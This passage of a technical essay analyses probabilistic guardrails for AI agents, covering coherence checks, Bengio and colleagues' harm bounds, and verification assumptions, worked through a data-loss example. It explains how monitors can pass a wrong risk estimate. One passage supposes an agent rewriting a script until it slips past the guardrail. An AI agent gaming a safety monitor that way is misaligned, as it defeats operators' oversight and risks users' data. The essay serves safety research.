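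Sampling can also bring back incoherence, because answers estimated from separate samples may contradict each other. Answering every query from one stored sample prevents this, since the proportions in a sample form a joint distribution. But a stored sample of a million cases has a 37 percent chance of containing no case of R, and then it can't be used to answer questions about R.

### Probabilistic circuits

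A probabilistic circuit represents a joint distribution in a form that shortens the sums needed to compute probabilities. *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2024) describes it as a network of three kinds of node. A leaf stands for a statement or its negation. A product node multiplies its inputs, which must concern different statements, and a sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, which must concern the same statements.

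The chemical plant's table fits into a small circuit:

0.02 × [V × (0.3 L + 0.7 not-L)] + 0.98 × [not-V × (0.0041 L + 0.9959 not-L)].

Computing a probability means setting every leaf that contradicts the event to 0 and every other leaf to 1, then working upwards. For a leak, only the not-L leaves become 0, and the result is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.0041, or 0.010. For a leak with a stuck valve, the not-V leaf also becomes 0, and the result is 0.006. Dividing the second result by the first gives P(V | L) = 0.6. Any conditional takes two such passes, each taking time proportional to the circuit's size. Conditioning on an event with probability 10⁻⁶ takes no longer than conditioning on a common one, and the answer has no sampling error.

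Arya and colleagues note that finding the most probable complete scenario is NP-hard in many circuits. An operator could quickly compute the probability of data loss and still be unable to find the most likely way for it to happen.

The main drawback is a poorer fit. As *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) explains, being able to compute a function quickly is a much weaker property than being able to sum it quickly, so a designer who insists on fast sums has fewer models to choose from. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with Transformers, the networks behind current language models, and identifies two reasons why circuits fit less well.

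One reason is that a circuit's prediction is a weighted average of a limited set of fixed distributions. If those distributions give harm probabilities between 0.001 and 0.5, no context can bring the answer below 0.001. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the gap by averaging on a logarithmic scale and rescaling the result, but the changed model no longer has the sums and products needed to compute exact marginals.

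The other reason is that a circuit fixes in advance which variables it combines first, while a Transformer adjusts this to each input. Zhao and colleagues tested two circuit layouts on two synthetic data sets, one with links between neighbouring symbols and the other with links between distant ones. The table shows the average loss per symbol.

| Data | Matching circuit | Mismatched circuit | Transformer |
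|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring links | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant links | 3.14 | 6.30 | 3.02 |

If the losses are in natural logarithms, the mismatched circuit typically gave the correct symbol about 1/23 of the probability that the matching circuit did. Combining circuits with different layouts helped on a synthetic mixture of the two kinds of data but made almost no difference on newspaper text. A circuit is therefore a reasonable choice for a plant with a few hundred sensors and a known layout. It is a poor substitute for a predictor that accepts any question in ordinary language, because it needs a fixed list of variables as well as a suitable layout.

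### Fitting one joint distribution to the answers

An engineer can keep a more expressive predictor and replace its answers with those of a nearby joint distribution, a step called projection. For example, if a predictor gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the closest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.6 and 0.4. Projection lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the statement is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false.

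*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a better total score whatever happens, provided that the score rewards honest forecasts. Hess and Levine add conditions under which the closest coherent set is unique. Individual answers can still get worse when the total improves. In the example, if the statement is true, the answer about it worsens from 0.7 to 0.6, so a guardrail that uses only that answer loses accuracy.

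With conditional answers, the engineer also has to decide how much weight to give each query. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, measure fit by averaging the KL divergence of the joint distribution's answers from the predictor's over a chosen distribution of queries. They point out that the best joint distribution is undefined until the query distribution is chosen. The guardrail's four answers show how much this choice can matter.

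| Query | Original answer | Fit with equal weights | Fit with 99 percent of the weight on q(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(R) | 0.001 | 0.00071 | 0.00012 |
| q(H given R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q(H given not R) | 0.00001 | 0.0000055 | 0.0000007 |
| q(H) | 0.00006 | 0.00036 | 0.000063 |

Both fitted columns are coherent, but with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the guardrail blocks the action under equal weights and allows it when queries are weighted by how often the guardrail makes them. Here, weighting by frequency protects the suspect answer and divides the trigger's probability by eight to fit it.

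Wu and colleagues divide the remaining disagreement with the predictor into three parts. Some is unavoidable because no joint distribution matches all the weighted answers. More arises if the engineer allows only a simple class of joint distributions. The rest comes from having seen only some of the predictor's answers, and only this part shrinks with more queries.

Without a simple class, accuracy improves very slowly with more queries. Suppose the probability of one statement depends in an arbitrary way on 29 others, and is slightly above or below one half in each of the 2²⁹ contexts. The answer in one context then gives no information about the answer in another. Wu and colleagues' bound shows that reaching modest accuracy can take about 268 million queries, half of all the contexts, even if the engineer chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

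Their main theorem therefore assumes a pairwise joint distribution, with one parameter for each of d statements and one for each pair. For 100 statements that makes 5,050 parameters. After B queries, the smallest worst-case excess over the best such distribution that any method can achieve on average is, up to constant factors,

min{ R√(d/B), d²/B }.

In this formula R is a limit on the overall size of the parameters, not the trigger. The theorem has several conditions:

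- Every query asks about one statement given all the others, drawn uniformly at random, and repeats count towards B.
- The predictor always gives the same exact answer to the same query, though its answers may be as incoherent as they like.
- The number of statements is large, and R√d stays below a fixed constant.
- B is at least a constant times d³ and at most the cube root of the number of possible queries.

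For 100 statements and R = 0.1, their explicit upper limit on the excess is 0.002 after a million queries, 0.0002 after 100 million and 0.0000025 after 10 billion. These limits are in terms of queries, not computing time, since the method also averages over exponentially many contexts.

The theorem is of little use for rare harms. A pairwise distribution within these limits has log-odds of at most R√d, which is 1 in this example, so all its answers to such queries lie between 0.27 and 0.73. An answer of 1 in 10,000 requires R√d to be at least 9.2, which makes the upper limit's d²/B term about 2,000 times as large. The theorem also averages over all contexts equally, so the excess can be small even when the error is large in the few contexts that matter.

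### Fitting one direction can worsen the other

Wu and colleagues also tested projection on TabPFN-v2, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. They chose two columns in each table and collected four kinds of prediction: each column without the other, and each column given the other. They then fitted a joint distribution of the two columns for every test row.

An early version fitted only the conditional predictions. It changed the network's direct predictions for single columns by 0.207 in total variation distance, or about 21 percentage points on average for the most affected event. The final version held the direct predictions fixed. On a table of car ratings, its average disagreement with the conditional predictions was 0.040, compared with 0.504 for a joint distribution that treated the two columns as independent.

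The next test used a table of mushrooms and a table of bank customers, with three splits of each. Each table paired a two-valued class with one feature, which was the mushroom's cap colour or the way the bank had contacted the customer. Wu and colleagues fitted only one direction between class and feature and checked the other.

| Fitted direction | Checked direction | Mushrooms | Bank customers |
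|---|---|---|---|
| Class given feature | Feature given class | Better in all three splits | No clear change |
| Feature given class | Class given feature | Worse in all three splits | Worse in all three splits |

"Worse" here means further from TabPFN's own predictions than if the columns had been treated as independent. The study did not check the fitted answers' accuracy against true outcomes. Its result still matters for harm queries, because an engineer may have many answers for conditionals in one direction, such as the probability that a given fault was present when data was lost. Fitting a joint distribution to those answers can distort the reverse conditional, the probability of data loss given the fault, which the guardrail needs.

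### Ranges from trusted answers

An engineer who trusts only some answers can compute what those answers imply about the rest. George Boole posed this problem in 1854, as *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) recounts, and *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) describes it as a linear program. The program holds the trusted answers fixed and finds the lowest and highest values that another answer can take in any joint distribution consistent with them. Andrews and Sarkar use a closely related program to find Dutch books.

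Take three statements about a maintenance script: it reaches the backup server (R), it deletes the backups (D), and data is permanently lost (H). Suppose the engineer has good evidence that P(R) = 0.001, P(D | R) = 0.2 and P(H | R and D) = 0.5, and wants to know P(H | R). Only the four combinations in which R is true matter:

- a: D and H
- b: D without H
- c: H without D
- d: neither

The trusted answers give three equations:

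a + b + c + d = 0.001
a + b = 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002
a = 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001

So c can be anything from 0 to 0.0008, and P(H | R), which is (a + c) / 0.001, lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The range is this wide because c depends on how often data is lost when the backups survive, and none of the trusted answers covers that.

Adding a trusted answer for P(H) can narrow the range considerably. If P(H) = 0.0002, then a + c cannot exceed 0.0002, and the range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.2. An answer of q(H | R) = 0.5 would then contradict the trusted answers, so the engineer could reject it without measuring a residual. An answer of 0.15 would be consistent with the trusted answers, but they would not confirm it.

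Because R is rare, the range is very sensitive to errors in P(H). If the engineer knows only that P(H) is between 0.0001 and 0.0003, the upper end rises to 0.3, so an error of one in 10,000 in the trusted answer becomes an error of one in ten. In principle, the inputs can be ranges. For example, *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) derives the exact range for one conditional probability from ranges for three others.

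The program has one unknown for each combination of statements, so a long list makes it too large to solve directly. Column generation starts with a few combinations and adds others only if they would widen the range, though finding the next one can itself be a hard problem. Leaving out a trusted answer to save time is safe because it can only widen the range. But stopping the search for combinations early can make the range too narrow, with a reported upper end below the true one.

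### Averaging over explanations at run time

In the Scientist AI design, the system can query the network for q(y | x) directly, or it can answer more slowly by having the Explainer propose statements that might be relevant to the question. The predictor then estimates how likely those statements are and how likely y is in each case, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast intuition and the average to slow, explicit reasoning. For example, a good proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression does.

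Suppose the predictor's direct answer for the probability that a script causes data loss is 0.00006. If the Explainer proposes R, the average implied by the predictor's other three answers is 0.00051, and the guardrail blocks the script. The new answer agrees with the predictor's answers about R because the system calculated it from them. Applying this method to many questions should remove contradictions of that kind.

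The published design samples the truth values of the proposed statements from the predictor, so it often misses rare triggers. With 100 samples, R is false in all of them about 90 percent of the time, and the average is then 0.00001, even lower than the direct answer. A weighted sum over both cases avoids this, but the number of calls to the predictor grows quickly with the number of statements. Three proposed statements have eight combinations, which take 15 calls to evaluate. Ten such sets take 150 calls, compared with one for the direct answer.

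Even exact averaging can give contradictory results, because every number in it comes from the same predictor. Suppose that in another run the Explainer proposes a different statement, that nobody is on shift (S), and the predictor answers q(S) = 0.3, q(H | S) = 0.0001 and q(H | not S) = 0.00004. The average is then 0.000058, which agrees with the direct answer, but the average over R is nearly nine times as large. Averaging the two results gives 0.00028, which matches neither set of answers. The contradiction goes undetected if the Explainer never proposes R.

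Evidence from ordinary language models is also discouraging. Potash found no association between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, either across seven models or across rewordings of the same question for a single model. This does not test the Scientist AI design, because longer reasoning is not the same as a structured average. Potash's calculated answers are closer to that design because they were averages over possible causes, and for two of the models they were less accurate than the direct answers.

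The slower method does give an auditor more to check. Bengio and colleagues' system can return the proposed statements with its answer, so a dangerously low harm estimate comes with the intermediate judgments that led to it. An auditor can test those judgments for coherence with a small linear program, or notice that the proposed statements omit the backup server.

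## What a verifier may assume in a harm bound

An agent proposes a maintenance script, and its operator will accept at most a 0.0002 probability of permanent data loss. The predictor's estimate is 0.00006. Before anyone relies on that estimate in a safety argument, a verifier has to know what the operator assumes about the predictor and what evidence supports the assumption. Two papers by Yoshua Bengio and different co-authors are relevant here. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses exact probabilities to derive an upper limit on harm, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training can bring a network close to such probabilities.

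### The Bayesian-oracle harm bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues address the problem that several theories of the world can fit the same data and still disagree about harm. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. It is safer to use the highest harm probability given by any member whose theory is still plausible.

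Suppose two theories about the script remain. Under both, the script reaches the backup server (R) with probability 0.001, and if it doesn't reach the server, data loss (H) has probability 0.00001. Under theory A, staff can always recover what the script deletes there, while under theory B they fail half the time.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Average, weighted by posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of the theory | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
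| P(H given R) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| P(H) | 0.00001 | 0.00051 | 0.00006 |

A guardrail that uses the average allows the script. If theory B is correct, the real risk is two and a half times the operator's limit.

The first version of the bound assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed source. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and selects the theory with the largest product. Here theory B has the larger product, 0.000051 against 0.000009, so the bound is theory B's harm probability, 0.00051. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, once there is enough data, the selected theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but their proof does not show how much data is enough.

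The second version drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. It holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

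If theory B had a prior of 0.2 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.01. Theory B then stays in, and the guardrail blocks the script. At α = 0.2 theory B drops out and the bound falls to 0.00001. (A weaker version divides the largest product by δ times the prior. It gives 0.0051 here, ten times looser, and can exceed 1.)

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior, and a careful designer will choose a very small α and give up some usefulness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions, where any reward above a set level caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With a large α, it overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5, the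 guardrail usually underestimated it.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. The operator of the maintenance scripts has the same problem. Ten thousand scripts, each with a loss probability of 0.0002, give an 86 percent chance of at least one loss.

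### The answers the bound needs

To compute the bound, the guardrail needs the probability of each theory given the data, and the probability of harm given the action, the data and each theory. The test had only 1,024 candidate theories, few enough for exact calculation. In realistic settings, a network would have to estimate both probabilities.

The theory that determines the bound will often be improbable, so the bound depends on the kind of answer that consistency training constrains least. If the network gives theory B a posterior of 0.005 instead of 0.1, theory B is excluded at α = 0.009 and the bound falls from 0.00051 to 0.00001, which is low enough for the script to pass. If the network keeps theory B but puts its P(H given R) at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.00006, and the script also passes.

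Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, sorts such errors by how much damage they do. Treating a false theory as plausible makes the guardrail too cautious. Developers can measure small numerical errors during training and allow for them. Missing a plausible theory is the serious danger, because sampling from the network will almost never find it. Bengio suggests searching with a more exploratory model and making sure the network considers every theory that people have written down, which would leave only the theories that humans have missed too.

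Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's dangerous errors, and how to keep an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the risk estimate. Their theorem is about exact posteriors, so a verifier applying it to a network's estimates needs a separate argument that those estimates are accurate.

### The 2026 case for the Scientist AI predictor

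Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make one argument about accuracy and another about safety. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of their paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

The accuracy argument first requires the training loss J to be zero for the Bayesian posterior and positive for every other predictor. A consistency penalty alone cannot meet this requirement because it is zero for every coherent predictor, so J must also tie the predictor's answers to the data and the prior.

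Next comes an assumption about convergence, numbered 4.13 in the paper. Write λ for the distribution of queries that users make after deployment, Q_t for the predictor after training for time t, and P_n for the posterior given n records. The assumption is that some margin δ_t shrinks to zero while

λ( |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t ) → 0.

In other words, the share of deployment queries with an error above the margin also shrinks to zero.

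This result implies a property called epistemic caution. At level ρ, a failure is an answer below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or an answer above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. Every failure is an error of more than ρ/2, so once δ_t is below ρ/2, failures are rare under λ and become rarer with training.

For rare harms, the choice of ρ determines which underestimates count as failures and when the derivation applies. Suppose the posterior probability of data loss is 0.00051 and the predictor answers 0.00006. At ρ = 0.01, this underestimate does not count as a failure, because the posterior is not above 0.01. At ρ = 0.0002 it does count, but the derivation applies only after δ_t has fallen below 0.0001.

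Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add the caveat that "the guarantee we provide is distributional", so the guarantee allows overconfident answers to infrequent queries. If one deployment query in a million concerns a script that reaches the backup server, the predictor could fail on every such query and still have an overall failure rate of one in a million.

The safety argument is about hidden goals. It counts a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

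probability that the current predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

When all possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands of similar loss, R (in this formula only) is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were 10⁻⁹ and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. In practice, neither number can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

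The case for a small R depends on the harm requiring many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1 percent of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Losing data through one script takes only one wrong answer, so the same calculation gives 1 percent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument.

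These bounds also measure safety against the posterior, which can itself underestimate a hazard. They need the further assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep total harm acceptable over the whole deployment, because many individually acceptable releases can add up to a large risk.

### Convergence without a common deadline

A loss that gives every query positive weight determines every answer in the limit. Suppose the i-th query has weight 2⁻ⁱ, and let J be the weighted sum of squared errors. J is zero only if every answer equals the posterior, and as J approaches zero, so does the error on any particular query.

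However, this does not guarantee that all the errors are small at the same time. For example, a training run could, at each stage k, give the right answer to every query except query k, where its answer is off by 0.5.

| Stage k | Loss | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00024 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.5 |

The predictor answers each query wrongly at only one stage, so every answer converges. If deployment queries follow the same weights, the share of wrong answers at stage k is 2⁻ᵏ, so the run also satisfies the convergence assumption and epistemic caution. Yet at whatever stage a verifier receives the predictor, it has a serious error on some query. Real training won't behave like this, but the assumptions do not exclude it.

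Bengio, Richardson and colleagues limit the length of queries, so the number of queries is finite and a common deadline exists in theory, but it is far out of reach in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If all of them were queries, at least one would have a weight of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less. Guaranteeing an error below 0.0001 on every query would then require a loss below about 10⁻¹⁰².

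They also require training to give safety-related queries a minimum combined share of the weight. This helps the group more than it helps any single query. If a million harm queries share 10 percent of the weight equally, each has a weight of 10⁻⁷, and answering 0.00006 instead of 0.00051 on one of them adds only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to a squared-error loss.

### Margins, abstention and guardrails

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues know that their accuracy results hold only in the limit of infinite training, and they propose conservative margins for finite training. Suppose the error is at most δ on all but a small share β of queries. An operator with a harm limit of 0.0002 can then allow a script only if the predictor's answer is below 0.0002 − δ. With δ = 0.0001, the cutoff is 0.0001, so the answer of 0.00006 still passes, even though its error is 0.00045. A margin that large would block every script,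 because it is more than twice the limit itself. Margins work for ordinary small errors, but not for the larger errors that can occur in the share β.

The reply also proposes that the system abstain when its uncertainty is large, which works if that uncertainty is detectable. But a wrong answer of 0.00006 looks the same as a right one, so the signal to abstain has to come from something other than the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest a separate estimator of the error in the predicted risk as a candidate for future work. They also point out that abstaining is safe only where doing nothing is safe. Blocking a script that frees space on a nearly full disk could cause a loss.

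The paper's reply ends with a guardrail that compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Both come from the same predictor, so an error in the predictor can carry over into the guardrail. The paper also clips probabilities at a small constant to avoid infinite log-odds. An engineer has to set that constant well below the harm threshold, as with the floor in an audit's scoring.

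*AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Scientist AI predictor with controls that are at least partly independent of it. For the maintenance script, file permissions might stop nine in ten attempts to reach the backup server. If so, P(R) falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the probability of data loss is at most 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011, even if every script that reaches the server destroys the data. This argument is much better than adding a margin because it does not use the predictor's answer about what happens on the server.

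### Four candidate assumptions

An operator who does rely on the predictor's answers could make several assumptions about their coherence. The table lists them from least to most defensible.

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is coherent on every query | A construction that guarantees coherence | Accuracy |
| The average residual is low under a declared query distribution | Fresh draws from that distribution, and proof that deployment follows it | Any particular answer |
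| The answers on a finite list are coherent to within a tolerance | The list, the answers, and a joint distribution that fits them | Everything off the list, and accuracy |
| The answers behind the present decision agree to within a tolerance | A record of the queries made for that decision | Unlisted triggers, and accuracy |

A verifier cannot soundly assume that a trained network is coherent on every query. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not expect this of their own predictor, and no polynomial-time method can check it for every network unless P = NP. A verifier can assume coherence for a probabilistic circuit because the circuit's design guarantees it.

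Average coherence is a legitimate statistical claim and useful for comparing predictors. The developer has to publish the query distribution, the type of residual and any constant added before taking logarithms. A low average limits how common large violations are, but it doesn't rule one out for a particular query, and it applies only while deployment resembles the test. An agent can break that condition without intending to deceive. If the predictor badly underestimates the risk of one script in 10,000, an agent that keeps rewriting its script until one version passes has a 63 percent chance of finding such a script within 10,000 independent attempts.

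An auditor can make a much firmer claim of coherence about a finite list of queries by producing a joint distribution that fits the recorded answers. The claim covers only those queries, as worded, for that version of the predictor. An answer about maintenance scripts in general does not cover a particular script with a particular history of commands, and the result no longer applies once the predictor is updated.

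A run-time check avoids this mismatch because it uses the actual script and context. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related monitor. Before an agent's tool call runs, the monitor computes an upper limit on the probability that the call violates a policy, without assuming that the uncertain facts involved are independent. In one example, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing sensitive information. Each message passes a threshold of 0.5 on its own, but the probability that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 0.70, so a monitor that combines them blocks the call. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so the monitor uses a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

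The monitor's guarantee depends on its inputs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that classifier errors still carry through to the result. They also assume that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail, and leave it to others to validate that assumption.

The record of a consistency check should include the size of each residual. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that run-time monitors typically report only whether a constraint holds, without quantifying confidence in a failure probability. A residual of 0.39 nats passes when the tolerance is 0.4, but an engineer would want to see the value.

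### The rare trigger at a limit of 0.0002

In the earlier guardrail example, the predictor's direct answer, q(H) = 0.00006, is below the limit of 0.0002. Its other three answers, q(R) = 0.001, q(H | R) = 0.5 and q(H | not R) = 0.00001, imply a probability of about 0.00051 for H, which is above the limit.

A verifier who assumes coherence everywhere has no reason to ask for the other three answers and lets the script run. A verifier who assumes only average coherence also lets it run if they treat a low penalty as permission to trust the direct answer. If the verifier assumes coherence only on an audited list, the result depends on what the list covers. If it covers this script and the backup server, the predictor fails the audit and the operator cannot use the assumption. If it covers only other scripts, the audit provides no grounds for allowing this one.

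The run-time check takes three more calls to the predictor. The two routes differ by 2.1 nats, far above a tolerance of 0.4, so the guardrail blocks the script and alerts an engineer without having to work out which answer is wrong. If 0.00006 was right, the guardrail has delayed a harmless script. Some such delays are inevitable, and they become more common if the guardrail computes the total over many triggers and blocks whenever any one of them gives a high figure.

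### A predictor that passes every check

If q(H | R) is 0.05 instead of 0.5 and the other three answers stay the same, the computed total becomes 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00006, which matches the direct answer. Suppose the true probability of data loss, once a script reaches the backup server, is 0.5.

| | Contradictory predictor | Coherent predictor | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
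| P(H given R) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| P(H), direct answer | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00051 |
| P(H), computed from the other answers | 0.00051 | 0.00006 | 0.00051 |
| Guardrail with a run-time check | Blocks | Allows | Should block |

The chain rule holds, the total over R and not R adds up, and no bettor can make a Dutch book. If the predictor also answers that 83 percent of losses involve the backup server, that is consistent too, although the true figure is 98 percent. A longer audit would find no inconsistency as long as every answer came from the same mistaken joint distribution. The operator would expect 0.6 losses among 10,000 such scripts and get about five.

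Consistency training could turn the contradictory predictor into the coherent one. An additive penalty pushes q(H | R) down harder than it pushes q(H) up, as the gradients in the earlier example showed. The penalty would then fall to zero, and the operator would lose the only warning they had.

Even an ideal Bayesian predictor would answer 0.05, because that is exactly the posterior average of theories A and B in the first table. In that situation the bound of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues does better than any coherence check, because it still considers theory B and so blocks the script. An operator whose predictor can answer questions about rival theories should therefore ask what each plausible theory implies, rather than rely on the average. This approach fails if the network no longer represents theory B. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes a similar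 point about robots, that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses the model represents.

Faulty records can produce the same answer. Suppose the backup software marks a restore as successful when the job finishes, whether or not anyone can open the files. The logs then show losses in 5 percent of cases when the real figure is 50 percent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of failure. A theory about the harm that occurs and a theory about the harm that people record make the same predictions while the recording works, so data cannot distinguish them. Once the recording fails, more data tend to count against the true theory.

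### How much data would settle it

The operator can test the doubtful answer directly by running scripts that reach a copy of the backup server and having staff open the restored files. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson formula to compute upper limits from labelled tests of this kind. If n trials produce no losses, the upper limit on P(H | R) at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In the last column, P(R) = 0.001 and P(H | not R) = 0.00001 are treated as known.

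| Trials with R, no losses | Upper limit on P(H given R) | Upper limit on P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00101 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.00027 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.00019 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 0.00006 |

Fifteen clean trials would be enough to get below the operator's limit, and 59 would support the predictor's own figure. If the true probability is 0.5, the chance of fifteen clean trials is about one in 33,000. So a few afternoons of trials would reveal a mistake that no amount of coherence testing could, but only if someone had thought of the backup server and could build a realistic copy.

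*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting every test result next to the claim it supports. Fifteen clean trials are about 15,000 times as likely if the loss rate is 5 percent as if it is 50 percent, but only about twice as likely if the rate is zero as if it is 5 percent. An operator should therefore not cite them as evidence that the server is safe.

The other two inputs also need evidence. Access logs can supply a limit on P(R). Limiting losses without the trigger to 0.00001 takes about 300,000 clean runs, the most testing of any number in the calculation. Because the chances of error add up, three limits that each hold with 95 percent confidence hold together with at least 85 percent confidence. Raising the joint confidence to 95 percent requires higher confidence in each limit, which increases the table's fifteen trials to twenty.

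### Wording the assumption

Developers often leave the assumptions in a safety case vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses whether developers state their key technical assumptions and give evidence that they are justified. It gives one framework only half marks on this criterion because the developer acknowledged that its safety cases need many assumptions but did not say what they were. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says each monitored assumption should have a signal, a threshold at which it stops being valid, a response with a deadline, and a named authority to resolve the problem.

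The predictor's answers are about the particular script, but they lack the guarantee that trial results give for the kind of script tested. The wording below for the maintenance guardrail therefore uses both.

The operator assumes, with 95 percent confidence, that a submitted maintenance script has a probability of at most 0.0002 of passing the guardrail and then causing permanent data loss, but only if three conditions hold. First, for each trigger on the attached list, the operator multiplies an upper limit on the trigger's probability by an upper limit on the probability of loss given the trigger. The sum of these products, plus an upper limit on loss with no listed trigger, must be at most 0.0002. All limits must come from access logs and from trials on the current backup system in which staff opened the restored files. Second, the predictor's direct answer for the script and the total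 computed over each listed trigger must all be below 0.0002 and agree to within 0.4 nats. The guardrail must put each query in a separate session, use the attached wording and record every answer. Third, the guardrail must block the script if the second condition fails or the answers take longer than 30 seconds, and only the engineer on duty may release it. The assumption lapses 90 days after the latest trials, or as soon as anyone changes the predictor, the wording, the backup system or the agents that write the scripts. The operator does not assume that the predictor is coherent on any other query, that a low consistency penalty limits the error in any single answer, or that answers are correct because they agree. For triggers missing from the list, the only protection is the limit on loss with no listed trigger.
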